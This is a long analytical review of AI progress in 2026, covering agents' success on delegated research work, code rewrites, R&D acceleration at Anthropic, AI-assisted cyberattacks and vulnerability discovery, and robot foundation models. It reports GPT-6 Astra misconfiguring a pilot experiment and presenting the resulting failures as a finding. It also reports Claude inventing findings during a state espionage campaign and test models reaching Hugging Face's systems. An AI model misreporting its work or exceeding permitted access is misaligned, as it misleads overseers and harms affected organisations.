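Companies that use coding agents daily have long records of what staff asked for and how it turned out. At OpenAI, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Engineers elsewhere used agents to rewrite two very large programs in days or months. These records cover real work, but they have no control group, and the companies choose what to publish. Time horizons estimated from these records are also much shorter than those from benchmarks, which has led to a dispute about how fast agents are improving.

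### OpenAI's records of delegated work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how its research staff use coding agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of tokens a day at customer prices, and the top tenth by usage more than $7,000. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the highest spending at $23,000 a day. Over 250 working days, the median comes to more than $150,000. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked, though this measures running time, not output.

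OpenAI assessed the agents' success on tasks that researchers, including managers and infrastructure builders, had delegated to them in the course of their work. It sorted the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and used an agent-based AI classifier to judge the outcomes. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

Leaving these tasks out could change the result a lot. Suppose the classifier could not decide on 30 of every 100 tasks, and the agent succeeded on 46% of the other 70. The true success rate across all 100 could then be anywhere from 32% to 62%. The undecided tasks probably include many that call for judgement, which agents tend to do worse on, so I expect the published rates to be too high.

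In the six months before the September report, researchers also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI nevertheless says it has met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The human direction is an important part of that definition, given how often researchers intervened.

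OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) updated the measurements in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the rates for tasks that agents completed without intervention.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in between, so better models are the obvious explanation. Researchers may also have learned to write clearer requests and to avoid tasks that agents usually fail.

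The type of task matters at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. A training run produces measurements continuously, and many faults show up clearly in them. Inference code has to be fast as well as correct, and it depends on the details of the company's chips and internal systems. Udinmwen's headline calls the low score a failure at "core software engineering", which is too broad, because inference code is a specialised part of the field.

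This spread in success rates makes the overall trend harder to interpret. OpenAI reported in September that researchers' use of agents had grown in every category since January, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs. If, for example, monitoring rose from 10% to 30% of all tasks, while agents kept succeeding on 79% of monitoring tasks and 35% of everything else, the overall success rate would rise from 39% to 48% without any improvement in the agents. A shift like this is unlikely to explain all of a doubling, but it could explain part of it.

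OpenAI also counts experiments per active experimenter. The number reached a record in August, but the company's computing capacity had grown too, so the increase can't all be attributed to agents. Researchers now ask their colleagues for less technical help, which is a simpler sign that agents are useful. Posts to one of the main internal support channels have declined, and one team has stopped holding help sessions.

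### Two large rewrites

The most impressive projects of 2026 were rewrites of existing programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines of code. The port took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude.

GitHub's project was larger and slower. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work, with support from a team, and put the AI bill at about $120,000, or 15 cents a line. The engineer estimated the job would once have taken a team a year or two.

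That estimate has no control group, and the developers in METR's first trial were badly wrong about how much time AI had saved them. But the estimated saving here is so large that even a big error would leave a real gain. For example, if a team of five would have needed a year, the work would have taken 60 person-months. If the engineer and supporting team spent ten person-months in total, the agents would have cut the work to a third even if the estimate of 60 were double the true figure.

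Rewrites suit agents because the old program already shows most of what the new one should do. Engineers can check the new version by giving both programs the same input and comparing the results. Bun was particularly well suited to this because its tests, mostly written in JavaScript and TypeScript, run the finished program, so they work whatever language Bun is written in. Rust also helps because its compiler rejects many memory errors before the program runs.

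The Bun port needed checks like these because it covered nearly 49,000 lines a day. A reviewer reading 500 lines an hour, eight hours a day, would need about 134 working days to read 535,000 lines. The engineer therefore had to rely on tests for most of the code. Tests can miss faults, and METR found that maintainers rejected about half of the AI patches that had passed them.

Neither project shows that an agent has a time horizon of a year. A rewrite breaks down into thousands of pieces, and an agent can translate many of them without understanding the rest. Under METR's method, those pieces would count as short tasks. Some decisions, such as how the new program should manage memory, are harder to separate from the rest of the work, but an experienced engineer can make them early on.

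Both cases also come from companies with a commercial interest in coding agents. Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025, and GitHub sells Copilot. Engineers are more likely to write up a rewrite that worked than one they abandoned, so two successes are weak evidence of how often such projects succeed. The cost of maintaining the new code is also unknown. If a serious fault appears in a year, someone will have to find it among hundreds of thousands of lines that no person wrote.

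### Epoch's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI tested agents on jobs with no old program to copy. In October, it gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch marked the results against a rubric of requirements it would also expect an employee's work to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task to the model.

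*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, at 65% each. Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision. In November, Hong tested six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none of them met Epoch's standard either.

The models may have scored 65% by meeting the easier requirements and missing the ones that would take up most of a person's time, so the score doesn't mean they did 65% of the work. For instance, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments somebody could run.

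While running a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. This would worry anyone who wanted to leave research to an agent, because the work would have passed an automatic check that the experiment had run and produced a report. A colleague who knew the subject would probably have caught the mistake, but only by looking at the set-up as well as the conclusions.

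The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required learning a style from examples. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many samples of Epoch's graphics, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one.

Epoch removed the basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing solved tasks keeps the test useful but makes the average score understate how much of Epoch's work agents can do. The test has only 11 tasks, all from one small organisation, so its scores are better for finding where agents fail than for estimating what share of office work they could take over.

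### Why workplace horizons are shorter than benchmark horizons

Naam bases his case against the best-known charts of AI progress on a comparison of 80% horizons on benchmarks and in the workplace. He estimates a model's benchmark horizon by converting its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmark scores into one scale, into a METR horizon. For workplace horizons, he uses OpenAI's November report and similar data that Google published in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. When he matches the models, the benchmark horizon is 33 times as long as the workplace horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google.

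Naam also compares the workplace figures with the best model available on 1 September, whose 80% horizon he puts at 26.7 hours. The ratios are 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, which imply workplace horizons of about 12 and nine minutes. The matched ratios of 33 and 41 measure the gap more fairly, because the larger ones partly reflect a difference between models. The similarity between the two companies' figures is somewhat reassuring, although they may have defined or judged their tasks differently.

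OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check on his claim. If the typical task takes 2.8 hours in the shorter band and 5.7 hours in the longer one (the geometric midpoints), METR's formula for converting success rates into time horizons gives these values.

| Horizon implied by OpenAI's data | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% reliability | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
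| 80% reliability | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The 80% values are extrapolations, because they are far shorter than any task in the two bands. Still, the October value of 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply, and the slow growth fits his claim that the workplace horizon has barely changed.

At 50% reliability, by contrast, the workplace horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than the 4.3 months METR found on its test suite. The gap between the benchmark and workplace horizons is also smaller. If GPT-6 Astra's benchmark horizon is a 40-hour work week, it is about 18 times the workplace figure. Results at the two reliability levels differ because success rates rose proportionally more on longer tasks, which flattened the curve. Naam's claim that AI is improving much more slowly than the benchmarks suggest therefore depends heavily on his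 choice of 80%.

#### Are people delegating harder tasks?

One reply to Naam is that people give agents harder work as the models improve, which holds the success rate down. People are making more ambitious requests. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of OpenAI's Codex by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the share of individual users who had submitted at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. The average task did not necessarily become ten times harder, because someone who makes many more requests is more likely to include at least one long one.

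OpenAI's time bands already correct for task length. The reply works only if a three-hour task in October was harder than a three-hour task in March, perhaps because researchers explained less or chose messier problems. That is plausible, but the growth in monitoring work would tend to make the October tasks easier. OpenAI could settle the matter by running its current agents on a sample of the tasks researchers delegated in March.

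#### Impossible tasks

Some requests are impossible for anyone to complete. A researcher may ask an agent to implement an idea that turns out not to work, or to repair a program the agent has no permission to change. METR tries to remove broken tasks from its suite, but everyday work still includes them.

Even a modest share of impossible tasks has a large effect on both the level and the growth rate of an 80% horizon. If 15% of delegated tasks were impossible, an agent would need to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Excluding those tasks from OpenAI's figures would raise the 80% horizon from 13 to 17 minutes in March and from 16 to 34 minutes in October, so it would have doubled in seven months instead of growing by less than a third. The 15% is an assumption for illustration, and OpenAI's real share could be much lower.

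#### Two different scales

I think the most important reply is that the two sets of estimates may be based on different people's time. METR times people who are new to a task. In a small comparison on METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, its 50% horizon of 2.2 hours would be equivalent to roughly 11 to 40 hours on METR's scale, and the upper end of that range would close the gap completely.

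OpenAI's unassisted rate is also stricter in one respect. If a researcher interrupts an agent that would have succeeded anyway, perhaps to add a detail or out of impatience, the task doesn't count as an unassisted success. In METR's tests, nobody interrupts the agents, and they start with complete instructions.

Together, these differences could explain most of the 33-fold gap. Excluding 15% of tasks as impossible would halve the gap to about 16-fold, and a further factor of five would reduce it to about threefold. Nobody has measured either correction on OpenAI's data, so the gap may still be real.

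Part of Naam's argument holds up as a good practical warning. Anyone deciding which jobs to leave to an agent should use the workplace figures, because real work includes unclear requests and impossible tasks. Those figures suggest that an agent that must be right four times in five still needs supervision on most work longer than about 15 minutes. The case for slow progress is much weaker. At 50% reliability, OpenAI's data fit a trend only slightly slower than METR's, and two measurements seven months apart aren't enough to show that the difference is real.

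### Research speed at Anthropic

Benchmark results give little support to another reply Naam considers, that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. In October, Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index, and according to Mantell and Stewart, Claude Opus 5.5 shared the top spot with GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic has published much less about its agents' everyday success rates, so outsiders can't compare the three companies directly.

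The best outside evidence on Anthropic is about how fast its models improve as a result of all this work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on 11 weeks that METR staff spent studying the company. Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held around 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic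 supplied free tokens.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index.

| Analysis | Speed of progress compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would mean that the acceleration is smaller than it looks. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would leave the main estimate largely unchanged.

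*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but only tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If progress has doubled in speed, AI alone would make it about 1.8 times as fast. With METR's low figure of a 1.3-fold overall speedup, AI alone would account for a speedup of about 1.2 times, and with its high figure of 3, about 2.6 times.

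The 80% figure is the least certain part of the assessment. METR calls it a guess and thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI.

Anthropic's safety policy also uses a doubling in the pace of progress as a threshold, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). The company reaches this threshold, for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it might meet the threshold imminently. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks it already has.

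The published numbers can't establish whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values above and below two, and METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, whereas the policy refers to overall capabilities. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

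Faster progress on benchmarks can coexist with the low success rates at OpenAI and Epoch. An agent that fails half of its longer tasks still saves time if a researcher can quickly recognise and discard the failures. As agents take over more of the coding, the remaining human work and the supply of computing power will limit progress more. OpenAI expects overall research to speed up less than its counts of code and experiments suggest. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration at Anthropic over the next year.

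## AI in real attacks and in the discovery of real weaknesses

Attackers have used AI agents against companies and governments. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign, and in August 2026 Taiwan confirmed that hackers had used AI agents against its government. Models have also found thousands of vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit) in widely used software, and researchers testing unreleased models have found weaknesses in cryptography. People repair software much more slowly than models can search it for flaws, so attackers probably gain most against organisations that are slow to install fixes.

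### What incident reports leave out

An incident report can establish that AI acted on systems outside a test, without their owners' agreement. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models that were being tested gained access to Hugging Face's systems. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes this access as inadvertent.

Incident reports are poor evidence of how common such attacks are. Unnoticed intrusions go unreported, and a developer can monitor only its own models. Anthropic, for example, cannot see an attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer. Published cases therefore come disproportionately from companies that monitor their customers' activity and report what they find.

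Those companies also choose which cases to describe. GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* (2026) says that Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic had banned more accounts, but included only those with enough detail for a thorough assessment. It concluded that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in how well they make many steps and tools work together (orchestration), and no longer in technical skill. Somebody who tried one crude request and gave up would leave little to assess, so the sample probably makes typical misuse look more elaborate than it is.

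Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic calls these cases the most notable and novel it has found and says they aren't typical, as WDBO also reports. CyberScoop sums up the report's message as AI having removed the skill advantage that state hackers once had over lone criminals. The cases can show that some lone criminals now do what used to take a team, but not that most could. RAND's trial with 2025 chatbots was too small to settle whether novices gained much.

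Nearly everyone who publishes on these incidents has an interest in how the incidents are portrayed. AI developers want to appear watchful, security firms sell protection against the threats they describe, and a government that has lost data may prefer to stress that it dealt with the problem. Claims about who was responsible for an attack deserve extra caution, because attackers hide their location and can leave misleading clues.

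### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to try to spy on about 30 organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to the Chinese state. The first targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins, which would be 10% to 20% of the targets if a handful means three to six.

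Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to move from scouting to attack, whether to use stolen login details and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked on a break-in for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving it. In another, Claude searched a database for two to six hours and a person spent five to 20 minutes on the results.

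People supplied about 3% to 5% of the working time in those two examples, even less than their estimated share of the whole campaign. These percentages measure only labour, and a campaign still depends on people if they make every major decision.

The main evidence for Claude's independence is the operation's speed, which peaked at several requests a second. No person could have typed that fast, so the work was clearly automated, but it is less clear how much Claude decided. The attackers had built a scaffold that tracked each attack and moved it from one stage to the next, and it relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source security tools. AI seems to have added speed and labour more than new techniques.

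Claude also frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported login details that did not work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers therefore had to spend time checking everything it claimed to have found, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic gives no error rate, so readers cannot compare Claude's performance in this campaign with its test scores.

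Outsiders can check little of the rest of the account. Anthropic names no victims and publishes no technical indicators (traces such as internet addresses) that would let other defenders look for the group on their own networks. The basic claim is still fairly believable, because a company has little to gain from falsely reporting that its own product broke into government agencies and made up results. But Anthropic does not explain how it calculated the 80–90% or what ties the group to China, so readers have to take both claims on trust.

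Other companies saw attackers using AI at about the same time, though in a smaller role. According to Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025), Google had found Russian military hackers using AI to write malicious scripts aimed at Ukrainian organisations.

### AI agents against Taiwan's government

On 12 August 2026, the Israeli security company Dream said that a team of AI agents had stolen data from an Asian government it did not name. The Financial Times identified the target as Taiwan, and Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed an attack the next day. *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026) covers both accounts. *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan*, a CNN story republished by ChinaTechNews (2026), gives more of Dream's figures.

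| | What the ministry has confirmed | What Dream or press reports allege |
|---|---|---|
| Time | July, with alerts from 20 July | Four days in July |
| Damage | A data leak from a cloud service | 85 user accounts broken into and 2,500 personnel records taken |
| Other targets | – | The nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies |
| Role of AI | Hackers combined manual work with AI agents | Up to eight agents chose their next steps without human help |
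| Origin | Overseas | Probably linked to China |

*資通安全網路月報* (2026), a monthly security bulletin from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, reports the data leak and names two open-source agents that the hackers used, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent. Both are scaffolds that can run on different AI models, so their names do not identify whose model the hackers used.

Dream says it recovered the agents' complete workspace, which would be unusually good evidence of what they did. But it sells cyber defence, and it declined to show Reuters the data. Its evidence of a link to China is that internal documents were in simplified Chinese, which many people outside the Chinese government also write. The ministry did not disclose where the attack came from (Focus Taiwan, *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites*, 2026). According to Reuters, Dream claimed only that the agents scanned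 the nuclear safety agency for vulnerabilities, which does not show that they got in.

The head of Taiwan's internet registry told CNN that this was believed to be the first disclosed case of a fully automated attack on a government. The ministry described a hybrid operation, which makes "fully" doubtful. Cris Thomas, of the code-security company Semgrep, told Reuters that somebody still had to choose the target and set the objective. Both descriptions could be accurate if people started the campaign and the agents then worked out most of the steps, which would make it similar to the 2025 campaign.

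According to the same bulletin, Taiwan's government agencies filed 145 incident reports in July, 38% fewer than in July 2025. Of the 145, 62 came from exercises. AI may have made this one attack faster without raising the total number of attacks, or it may have helped other attackers avoid notice, in which case their attacks would not appear in the count.

### Vulnerabilities in widely used software

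Developers and maintainers have published much better figures on the weaknesses that models find. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives about 50 partner organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities by 22 May.

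Anthropic also searched open-source programs itself. *Project Glasswing* (skybrian, 2026) quotes the model's estimates of what it found. Results of checks by six outside security firms appear on longform.social, and Openwall (2026) reproduces the count of reports and repairs.

| Open-source findings by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings, by the model's estimate | 23,019 |
| High or critical, by the model's estimate | 6,202 |
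| High or critical findings that outside firms had checked | 1,752 |
| – valid | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| – valid, and high or critical | 1,094 (62.4%) |
| Reported to maintainers, at any severity | 1,596, in 281 projects |
| Repaired, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 |

The outside checks suggest that the model usually identified real flaws but often overestimated their severity. About 28% of the findings checked were real but less severe than estimated, and 9% were false. If the rest are similar, the 6,202 findings include nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities.

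Only 6% of the reported flaws had a known repair. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier found this odd, suspected a problem with the data and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. Part of this has innocent explanations. Maintainers had received the reports at most six and a half weeks earlier, and publishing details of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. Neither reason applies once a repair is released, so Anthropic could answer the criticism by publishing details of the repaired flaws.

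Repairs were still slow five months into the programme, when the security company VulnCheck counted 202 repaired findings in 113 projects. If its count is comparable with Anthropic's, maintainers had repaired about 30 a month since May. At that pace, they would take almost four years to deal with the rest of the 1,596 reports.

VulnCheck also found more withdrawn or duplicate findings than repaired ones, and so doubted Anthropic's claim that over 90% were valid. Duplicates are weak evidence against that claim, because a flaw somebody else has already reported is still real. But they do mean that counts of findings overstate how many flaws were new to maintainers.

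The results for curl, a widely used program for transferring data, are more troubling. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received five findings from Mythos Preview. Three were false, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability. If 90.6% of findings were valid in every project, the chance of a result this poor would be less than one in a thousand. Curl may be unusual because many experts have already searched it, leaving fewer real flaws to find. Maintainers may also apply a stricter standard than outside security firms.

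Someone has to investigate every report, including the false ones. Stenberg had to investigate five reports to find one vulnerability. Anthropic says that finding flaws used to be the hard part, but that progress is now limited by people's capacity to assess reports and to write and distribute fixes.

The volume of findings is likely to grow. Johnson (2026), in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, describes an Anthropic experiment on 15 open-source projects. Agents working separately found 21 vulnerabilities using 6.5 million tokens, while agents sharing information found 266 using 27 million, about three times as many per token. At the list price of Claude Fable 5.2, 27 million tokens would cost at most about $1,100, probably less than paying engineers to check 266 findings, although Johnson thinks few organisations could pay for such a search.

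### Weaknesses in cryptography

A cryptographic algorithm is a mathematical method that keeps data private or proves who sent it. A weakness in such an algorithm affects every program that uses it, whereas fixing a software flaw usually requires a new version of only one program.

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes how the company's researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and to improve an attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and the reduced version has fewer rounds than the one people use. Neither result affected any system in use.

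On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said they had promptly reported them to the US government and that the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public".

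They did not name the algorithms, publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. It is also unclear from the statement whether both companies found the same weaknesses, and how much of the work the models did. The models' share of the work matters because finding a weakness alone would show much more ability than helping experts with a calculation.

The companies said their findings do not affect the US government's new post-quantum standards, algorithms that are designed to withstand future quantum computers and rest on different mathematics. The Financial Times has reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, takes the companies' statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of cryptography is imminent, though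 both companies are hurrying to replace their own older algorithms.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had already given some outside confirmation. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's chief technology officer called the discovery new and valid, and said it concerned algorithms in use. The NCSC had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. The agency has its own cryptographers and is unlikely to call a result valid lightly, but it too has an interest in replacing the algorithms faster, and independent academics have nothing to examine.

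Some of the July results are easier for outsiders to check than others. In a post about them on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that anyone can test a complete attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the key. That was possible for HAWK, where the attack on a weaker version takes a few hours. A result that only makes an attack somewhat faster, as with AES, is harder to verify. A computer-checked proof helps, but experts still have to check that it proves the right theorem.

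Green, quoted by Willison (2026), argues that there could be no better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because the world is already replacing its older algorithms and can test the new ones before relying on them. The December findings fit that argument, since the known weaknesses are in the old algorithms and replacements exist. His argument would fail if AI also undermined the mathematics behind the replacements, and at least one candidate, HAWK, was weaker than its designers thought.

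### AISI's search of its own cloud platform

Defenders can use the same abilities to search their own systems for weaknesses. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise by AISI on a copy of its research platform that contained no real data. Staff assumed that an attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access, and used several models to look for ways to reach other people's work. The tokens for the whole project cost less than £1,000.

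AISI tried three methods. A coding agent read the platform's source code, an autonomous agent probed the running system, and a security researcher directed a model and approved each action. Reading the code took the least effort to set up and produced the most reports of serious flaws. It then took the most human time, because many of the reported flaws were harmless or impossible to exploit, and only experienced engineers who knew the platform could tell which. The two methods that tested the running system needed more preparation but gave clearer results, and both uncovered the five-step route to other users' data.

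Tests by the security company XBOW support the same conclusion. Johnson reports that live interaction with a website or program helped models more than access to its source code. This reduces the advantage defenders get from seeing a company's code, which is usually private, because outsiders can often interact with its public systems.

The exercise also tested AISI's alarms, which matched those on the real platform. A basic commercial system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced one flagged some of the aggressive behaviour, such as repeated attempts to use other accounts' permissions. An organisation with only the basic system might have received no alert if a real intruder had done the same things.

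Every model that AISI used found something worth fixing, so a defender does not need the best one. But AISI had engineers who could judge the findings, and it controlled the platform it was fixing. A hospital that runs old software from several suppliers may have neither advantage.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Dream argues that AI has made competent attacks much cheaper without making defence cheaper. RAND's agents solved a whole set of hacking challenges for under $20, which supports the claim about attacks. The claim about defence is too strong, because AISI spent less than £1,000 searching its platform for weaknesses. Finding weaknesses has become cheap for both sides, but checking and repairing them still takes expensive human time, and only the defender has to do it.

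False findings also tend to waste more of a maintainer's time than an attacker's. A maintainer may spend hours showing that a reported flaw is harmless, while an attacker can try a doubtful password and move on, at the risk of setting off an alarm. A shortage of skilled staff has limited attackers in the past too, and an expert quoted by SC Media expects agents to ease that limit by letting one operator do the work of a whole team.

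Defenders' best advantage is that they can search for weaknesses first. Glasswing's partners had Mythos Preview two months before the public could use a model of its class. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. This head start is worth less when weaker models are good enough for an attack. XBOW's head of AI told Johnson that cheaper models, some of them open-weight, have become worth using for hacking because an attacker can afford to run them for longer.

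The value of searching first also depends on whether both sides find the same flaws. Suppose a company's software has 100 flaws and an attacker's model has a 20% chance of finding each one. If the company repairs 90 of them at random, the attacker still has an 89% chance of finding at least one of the other ten, and if it repairs 99, the attacker has a 20% chance of finding the last one.

But repairs are not random if the company has searched for flaws with a model similar to the attacker's. In Anthropic's experiments, AI agents often behaved alike where people would differ, so the company would probably have repaired many of the flaws that the attacker's model was most likely to find. It would need to search again whenever a stronger model came out, and the repairs would help only once they were installed.

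Adkins, Evron and Schneier warned in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) that AI could tip the balance completely towards attackers unless new kinds of AI-assisted defence emerged. Such defences now exist, but more than 100 companies warned in August that organisations had only months to prepare (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Several of the signatories sell AI or security services, so they benefit commercially from the warning, but the slow pace of repairs under Glasswing supports it.

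The evidence so far suggests that attackers have the advantage in the short term, though not against everyone. A company that runs current software, watches its network closely and installs security fixes within days may well become safer than it was before these models. An organisation with equipment it can't easily update will face cheaper attacks without benefiting much from cheaper searches for weaknesses. NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns that years of buying "tech on the cheap" have left many British organisations with such equipment.

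## Robots in trials and in commercial service

Robots already work without human control in some warehouses and mines and on city streets. They are much less reliable at handling unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar places. In the strongest public test of that ability, a company trial in September 2026, humanoid robots completed 56% of attempts at household chores in 30 homes that were new to them. Scores in simulation have risen very quickly since then, but few independent trials have tested real machines. Driverless cars have the best-documented record, though California barred Waymo's from freeways in November.

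### From camera images to movements

Most industrial robots repeat a movement that an engineer has programmed. A robot foundation model instead works out the movement from camera images. Given the instruction "put the mug in the sink", the model takes in the latest images, the instruction and the positions of the robot's joints, and outputs a short stretch of movement, perhaps a second long. Ordinary control software drives the motors to carry it out. The model then takes in new images and outputs the next stretch, and the cycle repeats until the mug is in the sink. Researchers call these vision-language-action models.

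A robot holding a slipping mug must correct its grip within a fraction of a second. Large models are too slow for this, so some designs divide the work. In Figure's *Helix*, a slower model interprets the scene and the instruction, and a faster one turns its output into movements 200 times a second.

Training usually has two stages. Xiaomi (2026) pretrained its model on 100,000 hours of movement recordings, made without robots in more than 1,700 settings. Software cut the recordings into short clips, and another AI model described what changed in each clip, such as a cup moving from a table to a shelf. The robot model learned which movements bring about a described change. Xiaomi then tuned it on a smaller dataset, including 7,200 hours recorded on robots in real homes, to teach it to follow instructions using a robot's arms.

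Pretraining appears to be worthwhile. *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), cites a comparison by the Toyota Research Institute that covered 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated attempts. A tuned general model did at least as well as models trained for a single task on nearly all the tasks.

The main difficulty is transfer, meaning success with objects, places or tasks outside the training data. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) describes it as a bigger challenge than agility or dexterity. A person who can make one bed can make almost any other, but according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), a different bed height or a duvet corner hanging in a new place can make a robot's practised movement fail. Errors also build on each other. If a gripper knocks over a mug, the new scene may be even less like the robot's training data, which makes another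 mistake more likely.

More varied training data helps robots work in unfamiliar places. The π0.5 model was trained on data from about 104 homes and then did nearly as well in new homes as a version trained in those new homes. But most demonstrations show a robot tuned for one task in one place, and Rivière and Denain advise readers not to assume that its skills will transfer to other tasks or places unless a trial has shown it.

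### Three benchmarks

Researchers need to test robots on many tasks, under fair conditions and at a reasonable cost. The three benchmarks below make different compromises.

| Benchmark | Set-up | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| RoboArena | Blind comparisons on real robot arms | Which model is better |
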